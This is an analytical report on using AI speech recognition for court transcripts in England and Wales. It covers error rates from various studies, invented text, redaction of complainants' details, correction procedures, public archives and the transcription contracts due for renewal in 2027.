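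By July 2026 the tool had passed its initial testing, and the Courts Service planned a controlled introduction for September and October, according to the Irish Examiner's *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money*. In the Irish Examiner's *'A powerful tool'*, the Courts Service said it had stopped several other AI trials because the accuracy, completeness or risk "was not acceptable". The tool that passed is for searching, which needs much less accuracy than an official transcript.

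The National Center for State Courts, which advises state courts in the United States, has also examined AI transcription. The Williamsburg Independent's *State court center studies AI transcription benefits and risks* (2026) describes AI transcription as "a promising tool" for making transcripts more available. This is a judgement about the technology's potential, so it cannot be compared with a measured error rate.

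### Interviews, body-worn cameras and dictation

In *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, the British researchers Harrington, Wormald and Buckley tested a harder kind of speech. They used CrisperWhisper, a version of OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper that aims for verbatim text, to transcribe research interviews with 13 men aged 19 to 29. The recordings came from a collection of Punjabi English from Bradford and Leicester. A word-by-word comparison of the speech and the transcripts found an overall error rate of 10.3%.

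The researchers had edited each file to contain only one voice and last no more than five minutes. The software never had to separate two speakers, which makes the result more worrying for a courtroom. But 13 young men are a small and unusual sample, and the test had no comparison group with a different accent. It is impossible to tell how much of the 10.3% came from the accent and how much from informal conversation, the microphones or the software.

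Error rates can be much higher on real police recordings. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence*, a July 2026 paper on body-worn camera audio, tested WhisperX, another system built on Whisper. The paper reports 84 wrong words, 46 missing words and 27 added words against a reference transcript of 484 words, an error rate of 32.4%. The camera had picked up background noise, interruptions and people talking over each other as they moved around. At 150 words a minute, 484 words is about three minutes of speech, so the result shows how inaccurate a transcript can be but is a poor guide to body-worn camera audio in general.

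Dictation is among the easiest speech to transcribe, because one person speaks close to a microphone and wants to be understood. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a November comparison of several dictation systems, found error rates of 0.8% to 2.5% on normal speech.

The table converts these rates into errors in an hour of court speech.

| Test | Audio | System | Amount of speech | Error rate | Errors in 9,000 words |
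|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy standard for suppliers | Crown Court hearings | Human typists | Every transcript | 0.5% | 45 |
| *Beyond Word Error Rate* | Dictation in a normal voice | Several | Short clips | 0.8% to 2.5% | 72 to 225 |
| Irish Courts Service | Court hearings | DAR AI Assistant | Over 30,000 words | 2.2% | 198 |
| Harrington and colleagues | Interviews, one voice per file | CrisperWhisper | 13 men, up to 5 minutes per file | 10.3% | 927 |
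| *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* | Body-worn camera | WhisperX | 484 words | 32.4% | 2,919 |

Even the best dictation result, on easy audio, has more errors than the standard permits. But the comparison is rough. The first row is the contract's standard for a finished transcript, which a person has had the chance to correct, while the other rows describe unchecked machine drafts. HMCTS has not published a measured error rate for its suppliers, so outsiders cannot tell whether human transcripts really contain 45 errors an hour. The researchers may also have counted errors differently, since some might treat "OK" and "okay" as different words and others might not. None of these systems is known to be the one used in Justice Transcribe, which could be more or less accurate.

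### Errors that change the meaning

The word error rate gives every word the same weight. Harrington and colleagues, however, also classified each wrong word by whether it made sense in context, whether it considerably changed the meaning, and how much it sounded like the word the man had said.

About 60% of the errors were wrong words rather than missing or added ones. Of these wrong words, 32.4% changed the meaning but still made sense in the sentence. With 927 errors an hour, that is about 180 false but plausible words an hour. About 63% of these also sounded like the real word, so even a person listening to the recording could accept them.

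If the same proportions applied at the Irish rate, an hour of court speech would contain about 38 plausible errors that change the meaning. A checker could remove every obvious mistake, leave all 38 of these in place, and still produce a transcript that meets the 99.5% standard. The figure of 38 is only an illustration, because the proportions come from different software and speakers, but it shows why HMCTS should count serious errors separately.

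Hesitations can have the opposite effect and make a useful transcript score badly. *Prompting Whisper for Joint Speech Transcription and Diarization* (2026) tested Whisper on Dutch speech and found that it captured only 7% of the most common filler words, such as "uh" and "oh", by default, and 63% when prompted for a fuller record. A test that counts every missing "uh" as an error would penalise the default version heavily, though few victims would mind the omissions. But a jury may form different impressions of a witness who answers "yes" and one who answers "uh… yes", and an appeal lawyer might want to know which it was. HMCTS therefore has to decide what "verbatim" means before it measures accuracy.

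The word error rate also does not measure whether software attributes words to the right speaker, and a misattributed line can make a witness appear to contradict herself. *Prompting Whisper for Joint Speech Transcription and Diarization* found a correlation of 0.43 between word errors and speaker errors, so differences in word accuracy account for less than a fifth of the variation in speaker accuracy (0.43² ≈ 0.18). HMCTS would therefore need to measure the two separately.

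### People talking at once

Most errors about who is speaking occur where voices overlap. The same Dutch study found that when two people briefly spoke at once, Whisper timed their words as if they had spoken in turn. In longer overlaps, the program that lines up words with the audio could give different words the same time. A separate program that identifies speakers then has to match voices to words using the wrong times.

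Newer systems handle overlapping speech better. *TellWhisper* (2026) describes one that identifies the words and the speakers together. In selected examples with up to 30% overlapping speech, the system usually attributed words correctly, and its few confusions occurred mainly around the overlaps. The test recordings were audiobook readings played through loudspeakers in a meeting room, so nobody in them interrupts in anger or changes what they were going to say.

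Judges and barristers mostly take turns speaking, so they may rarely talk over each other in sentencing remarks and legal argument. Cross-examination is harder to transcribe because a witness may start to answer before the question has ended, and a barrister may cut the answer off. If the errors cluster in those moments, the transcript will be least reliable for the most disputed evidence.

### Accents and noise

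The Irish result suggests that accents matter less than microphones, but research at the University of York is more concerning. It compared three commercial systems, from Amazon, Google and Rev, on standard southern English and West Yorkshire speech. The university reported that the systems made more errors with the West Yorkshire speakers, and that most of those errors were wrong words. Many were easy to identify, so a human checker should find those.

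Both findings can be right, because that study dates from 2023 and speech recognition has improved a great deal since. The Irish software may also have been trained on more Irish speech than the earlier systems were on West Yorkshire speech. HMCTS needs to test Justice Transcribe separately on speakers from places such as Bradford, Cardiff and Lagos.

People also struggle with accents they do not know. Harrington (2024), in *Towards improving transcripts of audio recordings in the criminal justice system*, tested human listeners as well as software and found that transcripts became significantly worse with more background noise and substantially worse with unfamiliar accents. A typist in London may therefore transcribe a witness from Bradford poorly. It would be unfair to require the software to be equally accurate across accents without checking whether the suppliers are.

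The researchers who tested body-worn camera audio found that speech-enhancement software consistently increased the number of transcription errors, whereas simply evening out the volume preserved the features of the speech that WhisperX needed. They used the enhanced audio only to work out who was speaking. Better microphones could help with future hearings, but a victim whose trial took place in 2023 depends on the existing recording, and HMCTS cannot assume that processing it will make the transcript more accurate.

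### Quiet and distressed witnesses

A complainant describing a rape may speak very quietly, cry or stop in the middle of a sentence. Whispered dictation is an imperfect substitute for such testimony, but it shows that transcription systems can miss quiet speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate* found that four systems left out whispered words. Each had an error rate of at least 50% on five or six of the 16 whispered clips and left out almost all of the speech in two to four of them.

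Software that detects speech can lose words before recognition begins. One version of Whisper had a filter that discarded audio it classified as silence. Its error rate rose from 1.0% on normal speech to 42.9% on whispers, and nearly all the errors were missing words. Another Whisper-based system's error rate rose only from 1.2% to 2.1%. The problem is therefore avoidable, but HMCTS has to test the complete system with the settings it will use, because a good published result for the underlying model would not reveal a badly adjusted filter.

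Missing words are particularly hard to detect from the text alone. If the software drops a witness's whispered answer, the transcript may show the barrister asking two questions in a row. A reader could conclude that the witness refused to answer.

### Invented text

Software can also fill a gap with words that nobody said. Scientific American reported that researchers at four universities found Whisper had invented entire sentences, some of them violent. In one case a speaker mentioned "two other girls and one lady", and Whisper added that they were Black. These examples come from an older version of the model, but they are still instructive because the additions are grammatical and fit the subject, so a reader has little reason to doubt them.

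Ellen Lefley, deputy legal director of the charity JUSTICE, warned in September 2026 that some newer tools may increase the risk. Hilborne reports that these tools use a language model to infer what a speaker said when the audio is poor or contains long silences. Lefley argued that developers had accepted invented text "as a design choice to improve performance". The transcripts are more readable and may well contain fewer errors on average, but some of the remaining errors will be harder to spot.

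In a court transcript, "[inaudible]" is often better than a good guess, because it shows readers that something is missing and where a checker should listen. Scoring by ordinary word error rate discourages this caution, because every marked gap counts as an error, while some guesses turn out to be right. HMCTS could correct for this by scoring marked gaps separately from invented words.

### Errors in social workers' records

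Much of the recent British evidence on invented text comes from social work, where staff use AI tools to record conversations and write them up. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), by an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, reports that 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025. The institute's February 2026 study drew on 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, across 17 local authorities.

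Most of the interviewees liked the tools. One told the researchers, "I can't imagine doing my job without it", according to Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. Some said the tools had halved the time they spent on documents. But interviewees also described two kinds of error.

Some errors were in the transcript itself. One social worker said the text often included "gibberish", and others found wrong or misspelt names. Court transcripts could contain the same kinds of errors.

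The more alarming examples mostly came from summaries. In the best-known case, the tool wrote that a client had shown signs of suicidal thoughts when the client had never mentioned them. The social worker noticed and removed the statement. Other summaries mentioned the weather or a family's pets but gave too little space to a child's distress about arguments at home. Social Work Today cites a separate study of summaries of care records, in which summaries from some models consistently understated women's health needs compared with men's. Summaries about men were much more likely to include words such as "disabled" and "complex".

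HMCTS can avoid errors like these by leaving out the summarising step, which a court transcript does not need. It must also ensure that no language model tidies the transcript before release, because rewriting a rambling answer could change the evidence in the same way.

Nobody knows how common the errors in social work are. Oliver Bruff, one of the study's researchers, explained in a CELCIS webinar on children's care, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, that local authorities evaluate the tools mainly by the time they save, and that many cannot afford to study the quality of the records. The interviews show that serious errors occur but give no rate to compare with the Irish 2.2%.

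The records can end up in court. In a lecture published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary in April 2026, the speaker said family court documents already "frequently contain AI-generated content", partly because social workers use transcription tools. The institute wants regulators and local authorities to write guidance for such formal proceedings, "with clear accountability structures", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

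Lefley's greatest concern was that some tools delete the audio within 30 days. If a summary wrongly states that a mother talked about suicide, and the council relies on it in care proceedings, she has no good way to prove that she never said it without the recording. A parent who did say something damaging could also falsely blame the software. The Crown Court is in a much better position because it can check its own recording if there is a dispute.

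The Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and justice* (2026), a review by Holli Sargeant of the University of Cambridge, found a similar shortage of evidence across administrative, civil and family justice. AI is spreading through these areas faster than independent researchers can assess its effects on the public.

### What checkers miss

Human reviewers are supposed to catch the software's errors. To meet the accuracy standard, a checker would have to find and correct 153 of the 198 errors in each hour (77%) at the Irish error rate, and 95% at the rate Harrington and colleagues reported. A checker who reached either target by fixing obvious nonsense would still miss some of the most harmful mistakes.

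Harrington and colleagues expect the errors that sound right and make sense to be the hardest to find. They did not test any checkers, but experience with police statements supports this prediction. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) assessed Hertfordshire Constabulary's tool for producing witness statements from video interviews with domestic abuse victims. The first version made some obvious errors, such as inserting the name of an Indian politician. It also replaced swear words with asterisks, although a witness statement has to include them.

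Other errors were more subtle. In one statement, the model wrote that the weather had been clear and that nothing had blocked the witness's view, though the witness had said neither. The model probably added these details because they are common in witness statements, which is probably also why an officer might not notice them. In another example, the officer wrote that a man had knocked the phone out of the victim's hand as she called 999, but in the AI version he took it from her and ended the call. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird doubted that an officer under time pressure would always check such a detail.

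These errors were again in a generated statement, and the tool's developers had largely eliminated the invented text by the end of the pilot. But the officers were checking interviews they had just conducted, an advantage that people checking court transcripts will usually lack.

Harrington cites research suggesting that jurors may never be able to "unhear" a misleading transcript, because it changes how they interpret unclear speech. Checkers could have the same problem when they compare a draft with the recording. HMCTS could measure this by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many the checkers find. It could also ask other checkers to type difficult passages without seeing the machine's version.

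Social workers' accounts suggest that the quality of checking varies greatly. Some told the institute that they spent two minutes looking for glaring errors, while others compared every line with their memory of the meeting and saved no time. None believed that errors had survived in their own records, but some had seen them in colleagues' records. Parker points out that nobody has properly tested how well this human review works, but allows that AI notes, despite their faults, could still be as good as those of an overworked social worker.

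### How much time checking uses

The time needed to check a transcript depends on the number of errors. Suppose that typing an hour of court speech from scratch takes five hours, as one transcription company estimates, and that a checker listens to the whole recording once and spends 20 seconds correcting each error. The 20-second figure is a guess, and the calculation assumes that the checker finds every error.

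| Error rate of the draft | Corrections per hour of speech | Total checking time | Time saved compared with typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 72 | 1 hour 24 minutes | 72% |
| 2.2% | 198 | 2 hours 6 minutes | 58% |
| 8% | 720 | 5 hours | None |
| 10.3% | 927 | 6 hours 9 minutes | It takes longer |

On these assumptions, software as accurate as the Irish system would more than halve the staff time. HMCTS would save a substantial amount, but a transcript of a whole trial would not be affordable. If the price fell in line with staff time, the seven-week transcript that costs about £28,600 at eScribers' lowest rate would still cost about £12,000. To cut the price to a few hundred pounds, HMCTS would have to let people check only part of the text, or pay for the checking out of its own budget.

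The force's data from the Hertfordshire pilot showed that incidents took longer with the tool, although most officers who used it thought it made preparing statements faster. Incidents that led to an investigation took 54 minutes longer, and other calls took 14 minutes longer. Since only about 11% of calls required a statement, the average increase was 18.5 minutes per incident, or between 43 and 67 minutes per shift.

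The software was an early version, and many of the officers worked in the unit for only a few months, so they had little time to learn it. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird also thought the longer calls might reflect more careful interviewing, and they considered the evidence on productivity inconclusive. Officers with dyslexia reported saving a lot of time, while those who already wrote well gained less because they spent longer correcting the drafts. Professional court typists resemble the officers who wrote well, which is a reason to measure their time directly instead of asking whether they like the software.

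HMCTS could save effort by sending the worst recordings straight to a typist. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) describes simple automatic checks for faint speech, background noise, distorted sound and long silences, used to warn readers which transcripts are likely to contain more errors. A similar check on Crown Court audio could stop a checker from spending six hours repairing a draft that a typist could replace in five hours, but it would not catch a plausible mistake in a clear recording.

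Removing the checker could also damage public confidence. In the same webinar as Bruff, Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment in which carers in England read about a social care assessment. One group read that the social worker took notes by hand, another that an AI tool wrote a summary which the social worker checked, and a third read about the tool with no mention of checking. The third group rated the process much lower on almost every measure. Carers rated the checked AI version higher than handwritten notes on some measures, including transparency, but lower on privacy. Victims might react differently to a court transcript, especially if they would otherwise have to pay £30,000. HMCTS should still tell them whether anyone has checked the text.

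### Why the number of hearings matters

A test can include many words and still give the wrong answer. If Justice Transcribe had an error rate of 0.4% in nine out of ten courtrooms, where the microphones work well, and 8% in the tenth, where they do not, its true average would be 1.16%, more than twice what the standard allows.

HMCTS has enough money to check ten hours of speech, or 90,000 words. If it takes all ten hours from one trial, it will probably choose a courtroom with good microphones, measure about 0.4% and conclude that the tool passes. If it happens to choose a bad courtroom, it will measure 8% and conclude that the tool is useless. It could instead spread the same 90,000 words over many randomly chosen courtrooms:

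| Hearings tested | Speech from each | Chance of including no bad courtroom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 90% |
| 20 | 30 minutes | 12% |
| 60 | 10 minutes | 0.2% |

All three cases involve the same amount of checking, but only the last is almost certain to reveal the problem. Words from the same hearing share a microphone, a room and a small group of speakers, so a second hour from that hearing adds much less information than an hour from another one. Real errors can cluster strongly, as they did in the whispered clips, a third of which accounted for most of the errors.

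The radio study accounts for this when it calculates the uncertainty in its error rates. It repeatedly draws new samples of whole clips, instead of individual words, and measures how much the result changes. HMCTS could do the same with hearings. The size of the Irish sample is hard to interpret because 30,000 words from 100 hearings would be much stronger evidence than 30,000 from three.

A random sample might include very few witnesses with interpreters, strong accents or quiet voices. HMCTS would need to add hearings with such witnesses, publish the error rates for those witnesses separately, and weight each group correctly in the overall average. It would also need to include some complete trials, because ten-minute extracts cannot show whether the software still attaches the right name to a voice on the fifth day, after several witnesses have testified.

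## From April 2026 to the 2027 deadlines: redaction, release and new contracts

An accurate transcript of a rape trial contains the complainant's name, which nobody may publish during her lifetime. Before the public can read the transcript, someone has to remove her name and any other detail that could identify her. HMCTS also has to decide who may have a transcript and how to correct errors. It has little time, because free transcripts of sentencing remarks should become available in spring 2027 and the agreement with the present suppliers ends on 30 June.

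### Redacting one trial

Suppose a man stands trial for raping Anna Marsh, a former colleague. The court's recording includes everything people said in the courtroom, even while the jury was outside. Anyone preparing a copy for the public would come across passages like these:

| Passage | Why it matters | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| A barrister says "Anna Marsh" | It names the complainant | Replace every correctly spelt use of the name |
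| The machine's draft has "Miss March" | People who know her could guess the real name | Search for similar spellings, at the risk of deleting the month |
| The defendant names the gym where they both worked | Her workplace could identify her | Highlight it for a person to consider |
| Anna mentions the corner shop at the end of her road | It shows where she lives without giving an address | Overlook it easily, because the phrase contains no name |
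| A boy of 15 gives evidence, and an order protects his identity | His name must come out too | Find the order if the judge made it in this recording, but not if it dates from an earlier hearing |
| The barristers argue over whether to ask about Anna's sexual history | The court hears such applications in private | Cut the passage, if the court's log shows where it starts and ends |

The Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 1992 forbids publishing anything likely to lead the public to identify Anna. It lists her name, address, school, workplace and picture as examples, but it also covers any other details that would let readers work out who she is. If the defendant were her husband, his name and the word "husband" together would identify her. The redactor would have to remove one, hiding either who committed the crime or an important part of what happened.

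Names are the easiest part of a transcript to redact, but even a small error rate can leave one in. Suppose people say Anna's name 300 times and software has a 99.5% chance of removing it each time. The chance that it removes all 300 is only 22%, rising to 97% if it has a 99.99% chance each time. Real software would do better than this on correct spellings, which a simple search can find, and worse on misspellings, so a transcription error can leave her name unredacted.

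Indirect clues are harder because they depend on what readers already know. A language model could highlight every place, job and relationship for a person to review, and today's models may do this well. Ministers said in March that AI could not yet anonymise criminal cases reliably, but they published no test results to support this. A human redactor can also miss a clue, particularly one that only local people would recognise.

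In the Commons committee on the Courts and Tribunals Bill, Kieran Mullan, the Conservative shadow justice minister, asked why anyone needs to redact words that the public could have heard by sitting in court. Jess Brown-Fuller, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson, said that a detail such as a corner shop could lead someone to a victim's home even after a redactor had removed the address. Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, agreed with her but otherwise said only that the need for redaction depends on the context and is most obvious in family cases, according to TheyWorkForYou.

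Few people sit through a rape trial, and they are also barred from publishing the complainant's name, whereas a transcript can reach thousands of people who can search it years later. But Mullan's argument is strong when the reader is Anna, who knows her own name and address. HMCTS could avoid much of the work by giving complainants a lightly redacted private copy, though it would still have to protect the boy. It might also have to leave out the legal argument about Anna's sexual history, because the law requires the court to hear it without her.

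The supplier's staff currently do all this. If HMCTS replaced the suppliers with its own tool, it would take on the redaction as well as the typing. A person reading 250 words a minute needs 105 hours just to get through the transcript of a seven-week trial. Software that highlights risky passages saves most of that time only if HMCTS trusts it enough to leave the other passages unread. Half an hour of sentencing remarks takes 18 minutes to read, so a full human check of those is practical.

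### Correcting a transcript after release

As of early December, HMCTS does not appear to have published the procedure for challenging and correcting AI transcripts that Sackman promised in January 2026. Meanwhile, it has introduced an AI transcription tool throughout the immigration tribunal. The tool mainly helps judges write notes and decisions, so ministers may not regard it as the kind of expansion Sackman meant. But a mistake in a judge's notes can affect an asylum decision, and the person appealing needs a way to challenge that mistake just as much.

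In the Crown Court, a correction procedure would have to cover, for example, a complainant who reads that a witness "did see him leave the house" but believes the witness said the opposite. She cannot check without the recording, so she needs to know whom to contact and how long she has. Someone with access to the audio must listen to the passage, and someone must decide what the witness said if the recording is unclear. HMCTS must then send the correction to everyone who received the earlier version, which might include the defence, a journalist and the Attorney General's Office.

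Under the present agreement, the ministry makes the final decision when a customer and a supplier disagree about accuracy. This is reasonable while a private company produces the transcripts, but if Justice Transcribe produced them, the ministry would be ruling on complaints about its own software. A judge could decide instead, though Sackman has said she does not want judges to spend much time on transcripts. A small independent team with access to the recordings would avoid both problems, at some cost.

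The Irish Courts Service avoids most of this difficulty because the judges and staff who use its AI transcripts can play the recording. Its list of risks includes "delays in audio availability", according to TheStory.ie. Such delays could also hold up corrections in England and Wales, since nobody can settle a dispute about a transcript without the audio.

In April Sackman told MPs that staff already have to check transcripts of a judge's summing-up for accuracy by hand before release. She called this "resource intensive", according to TheyWorkForYou, and gave it as a reason not to provide summings-up free to victims. Unless HMCTS relaxes this rule, AI would reduce the typing but not the review.

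### Who else wants transcripts

Anyone can already apply for a Crown Court transcript, so lower prices would mostly change who can afford one. After victims, defendants probably have the strongest claim to cheaper transcripts, because an appeal can depend on the full record and the free scheme excludes them.

Journalists already have some access. The judiciary publishes sentencing remarks online in cases of public interest, and broadcasters can film a Crown Court judge delivering them if the judge agrees. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026), the government laid legislation on 12 October 2026 to allow broadcasts of the Chief Magistrate's sentencing remarks and from the Administrative Court, which reviews public bodies' decisions. These arrangements favour cases that are already well known. A reporter studying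 how courts treat stalking, for example, needs the remarks from hundreds of cases that nobody filmed.

Rebecca Paul, a Conservative MP, gave the April committee another reason for wider access. People now post running accounts of high-profile trials on social media, and a victim may need an accurate transcript to show that one was wrong.

Researchers want transcripts in large numbers, and so might companies that train AI models on legal text or recorded speech. They face a separate rule. A supplier must not give outsiders transcripts "on a bulk or standing or systematic basis" without approval from HMCTS, Sackman told Parliament on 20 April 2026. The teams that manage the contracts and run the courts make the decision, with specialist advice when they need it. They consider four things:

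- whether the access complies with the law;
- whether it meets the requirements for security and information handling;
- what operational and reputational risk it creates;
- whether it is lawful, proportionate and "consistent with the original purpose".

Two of these criteria could block useful research. Sackman did not say whose reputation is at risk. If she meant HMCTS's, officials could refuse a researcher whose findings might embarrass the courts. The original purpose of a transcript is usually to serve one case, so a strict reading of the last criterion would exclude AI training and almost any study of many cases. A month earlier, Byrom had called the process "opaque". Sackman's answer gives the criteria, but does not explain how officials apply them or say how many requests HMCTS had approved or refused.

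### The case for a public archive

Byrom wants HMCTS to require suppliers to deposit every transcript they produce in a public repository. She suggests the National Archives could host the repository, since it already runs the government's online collections of legislation and judgments and holds some transcripts. A journalist could then read a transcript that an appeal lawyer had bought the year before.

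Such an archive would at first be small and unrepresentative, because most trials are never transcribed, and those that are tend to involve an appeal, a public controversy or someone able to pay for a transcript. Cheap machine transcription would change this. If HMCTS transcribed every hearing, researchers could compare how different courts treat similar offences, but the archive would also contain painful details of many thousands of people's lives.

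Opponents worry that a company could profile people by analysing thousands of hearings to predict how a particular judge will sentence, or by collecting everything a witness has ever said in court. Byrom replies that the current contracts already allow this if the customer can pay and the court and HMCTS approve. She is right that price is a poor safeguard, because it is more likely to stop a doctoral student than a large company. But requiring approval is also a safeguard, and an archive open to everyone would remove it.

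A searchable archive would also raise data protection problems. The law lets many convictions become "spent" after a time, so the offender no longer has to mention them to most employers, but an employer could find them in the archive with one query. The archive would also name witnesses and relatives who did nothing wrong and had no choice about appearing.

The strongest objection to publishing transcripts online is the risk to victims' safety. If a supplier leaves a complainant's address in a single paper copy, HMCTS can try to get it back, but if the transcript is online, other people can copy it before anyone notices the mistake. The risk grows with the number of transcripts. If one in a thousand contained a serious mistake, an archive of 50,000 would expose about 50 people.

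These objections apply more strongly to an unrestricted archive than to a restricted one. HMCTS could admit registered researchers and journalists first, record their searches and forbid them to identify anyone. Byrom herself wants penalties for misuse. She also wants a stronger Senior Data Governance Panel, which the ministry set up under the previous government, to oversee bulk access.

Sentencing remarks would be a sensible starting point because they are short enough for a person to check in full. From 2027 the state will pay to transcribe many of them anyway. Once a supplier has typed the remarks for a victim, the main extra cost of a public copy is a second round of redaction.

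### Six barristers make their own transcript

Some lawyers have stopped waiting for HMCTS. In September 2026, Judge Nicholas Rimmer at Southwark Crown Court in London allowed all six barristers in a trial to record the proceedings and transcribe them with software. He recognised that the decision might be "something of a leap into uncharted territory" (Rose, 2026, *Judge allows counsel to record and transcribe proceedings*).

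The Contempt of Court Act 1981 makes it a contempt to record a hearing without the court's permission, so the barristers applied jointly under the Criminal Procedure Rules. They wanted to concentrate on the witnesses instead of writing everything down. The case involved many technical exhibits, which made an accurate note harder to take and more useful. Rimmer thought the technology would probably make the barristers more productive and their submissions about the evidence more accurate.

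He attached strict conditions:

- The barristers may use the recordings only for trial work and preparation, and must not pass them on.
- The device must transcribe the sound itself, without using the internet.
- A barrister who wants an outside service may use only Plaud.ai, with a specified level of encryption, and must delete the recording from it immediately afterwards.
- Nobody may store the recording in the cloud or make it available for training large language models.
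- The barristers must delete their recordings as soon as practicable after the trial.

Each barrister also had to confirm that they were registered to handle other people's data. Plaud.ai was the only outside service whose security the court had been able to consider, so the ruling does not show that it is the safest. Allowing an upload to an outside company is in some tension with forbidding cloud storage. The judge presumably meant that the company may process the file briefly but not keep it.

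Rimmer said the only reason for the arrangement was that the Crown Court lacked "reliable provision of instant daily transcripts to professional court users", which other countries such as Australia offer. Suppliers do sell an overnight service. At the rates of eScribers, which serves other courts, a five-hour day would cost about £940 before VAT. Rose does not report whether the Southwark barristers considered this, but the judge evidently did not regard it as a reliable daily service.

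The ruling shows that barristers' needs differ from victims'. Barristers need the text the same evening and can tolerate mistakes, because they heard the evidence and can replay it. A victim can usually wait a fortnight but needs a text that somebody has checked. HMCTS could meet the barristers' need first, with unchecked drafts that they must not quote as the official record. Rimmer said he would welcome "accurate daily automated transcripts". HMCTS could later turn the same draft into a victim's transcript, so it would pay for the speech recognition only once.

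One Crown Court judge's ruling does not bind another, so other barristers will have to make their own applications. If many succeed, the number of private recordings of criminal trials will grow, and it will be up to individual barristers to delete them. An official service would be easier to control.

### The Courts and Tribunals Bill

None of this helps a victim whose case ends in a magistrates' court, where nobody records what people say. The Courts and Tribunals Bill should change that. Defendants convicted by magistrates can currently appeal to the Crown Court automatically and have the whole case heard again. The Bill requires permission to appeal and limits the new hearing to the disputed issues, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026). The Crown Court will then need to know what happened at the first hearing, so magistrates' courts will need recordings.

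Sackman had announced the recording equipment in December 2025, in an answer printed in Parallel Parliament's *Trials* (2025). She said it would spare victims and witnesses the trauma of a full rehearing. She did not say whether the government would publish recordings of trials without a jury, which was what she had been asked.

Mullan supported Brown-Fuller's April amendment on free transcripts of magistrates' hearings, arguing that once recordings exist, it would not be "sustainable" for defendants to get transcripts while victims could not. Siân Berry, a Green MP, said a transcript would let victims learn what people had said without the distress of hearing it in the courtroom.

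Brown-Fuller's amendment would have given victims a right to free transcripts. The discretionary power that Sackman offered instead, in a new section 108S of the Magistrates' Courts Act 1980, does not require the Justice Secretary to provide any and sets no deadline.

The difference matters more because the Bill will also keep more cases in magistrates' courts. It lets magistrates impose sentences of up to 18 months, or 24 if ministers choose, and ends the right of defendants in mid-range cases to insist on a Crown Court trial. The right to free sentencing remarks from 2027 covers only the Crown Court, so some victims who would have had that right no longer will. They will also lose access to the unduly lenient sentence scheme, which, as Mullan pointed out, does not cover magistrates' courts.

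In October, Alex Norris, now the Justice Secretary, dropped the Bill's plan for judges to try many Crown Court cases alone, except for complex fraud and financial cases. He kept the longer sentencing powers for magistrates and the limit on defendants choosing a jury trial. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) put the Crown Court backlog at nearly 81,000 cases, a record. Eight days later the government responded to all 180 recommendations in Leveson's review and accepted most of them, at least in principle. In its press release, it promised £17.4 million for video hearings from police stations and up to £5 million for staff to keep Crown Court cases on track, but did not mention AI transcription.

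The Commons finished with the Bill on 13 October. The Lords gave it a second reading on 27 October, examined it in committee on 10 and 16 November, and reached the report stage on 1 December, according to UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026). Peers must still give it a third reading, and the two Houses must agree on any changes before it becomes law. Sackman gave no date for recording in every magistrates' court, telling the April committee only that access could widen "over time, as recording capability expands".

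The software may also be hard to use in magistrates' courts. The ministry once tested speech-to-text on extradition judgments at Westminster Magistrates' Court. According to Slator, Baroness Levitt later told a Lords committee that accuracy was 94%, too low for extended testing. That is about 540 errors in an hour of speech, or 12 times what the Crown Court contract allows, even though a judge reading a judgment is easier to transcribe than most speakers. The test lasted 15 months and apparently began in November 2021, so it may be one of the pilots that Mike Freer dismissed in 2023 without giving a figure. Speech recognition has improved greatly since then.

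### Free remarks from spring 2027

Sackman told the April committee that victims would be able to request their free sentencing remarks "from as early as spring 2027", which allows for a later start.

The cost of typing should be manageable. The earlier pilot for victims of rape and other serious sexual offences received about 45 applications a month. If extending the scheme to all victims brought ten times as many applications, HMCTS would need 5,400 transcripts a year. At £50 each, they would cost £270,000, about 4% of the £6.8 million a year that the ministry expected to spend on its next transcription contracts. Ten times is a guess, but even meeting 50 times the pilot's demand would cost about £1.35 million a year.

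Staff time is a more serious constraint. Within the intended 14 days, staff must confirm that the applicant is a victim in the case, find the right part of the recording, check for reporting restrictions and, if necessary, get a judge's approval. Software that finds the judge's remarks in the recording and lists the orders in the case would help HMCTS more than faster typing. Ministers have not said that the study will cover finding remarks or listing orders.

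### Contracts without a mention of AI

The suppliers' agreement ends on 30 June 2027, only weeks or months after the free remarks begin. The ministry has been trying to arrange a replacement since 2024, and its notices to potential bidders show that it has changed its plans repeatedly.

| Notice published | Planned contract dates | Estimated value | Planned start of bidding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
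| September 2024 | January 2025 to January 2028 | £19.35 million with VAT | 9 October 2024 | Withdrawn by January 2026 |
| May 2025 | October 2026 to September 2029 | £18.4 million before VAT | 1 October 2025 | Revised in July |
| July 2025 | October 2026 to September 2029 | £20.4 million before VAT | 20 October 2025 | No invitation to bid by December 2025 |

The 2024 plan had six contracts for typing from recordings and two for transcription by people who attend the hearing. The Ministry of Justice (2026) marked it as withdrawn on 13 January without giving a reason. The second plan began with *Court Reporting and Transcription* (Ministry of Justice, 2025), which described the work only as producing court transcripts. By July the ministry had raised the estimate by £2 million and listed typing from recordings, attendance at hearings and instant transcription. The longer list may explain the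 higher estimate.

None of these notices mentions AI, but they are short and all predate the study, so the omission is weak evidence about what the ministry will eventually ask for. The ministry could still include AI in the detailed specification that bidders receive later.

The timetable is more worrying. The Ministry of Justice had not invited bids by December 2025, and in March 2026 Byrom still described the next tender as something to prepare for. It is unclear whether the ministry has invited bids since. The July 2025 plan allowed more than 11 months between the invitation and the start of the contracts. If the ministry invited bids in early December 2026 and took as long, the new contracts would start in mid-November 2027, four and a half months after the present agreement ends. To avoid that gap, it would need to run a faster competition or temporarily extend the agreement.

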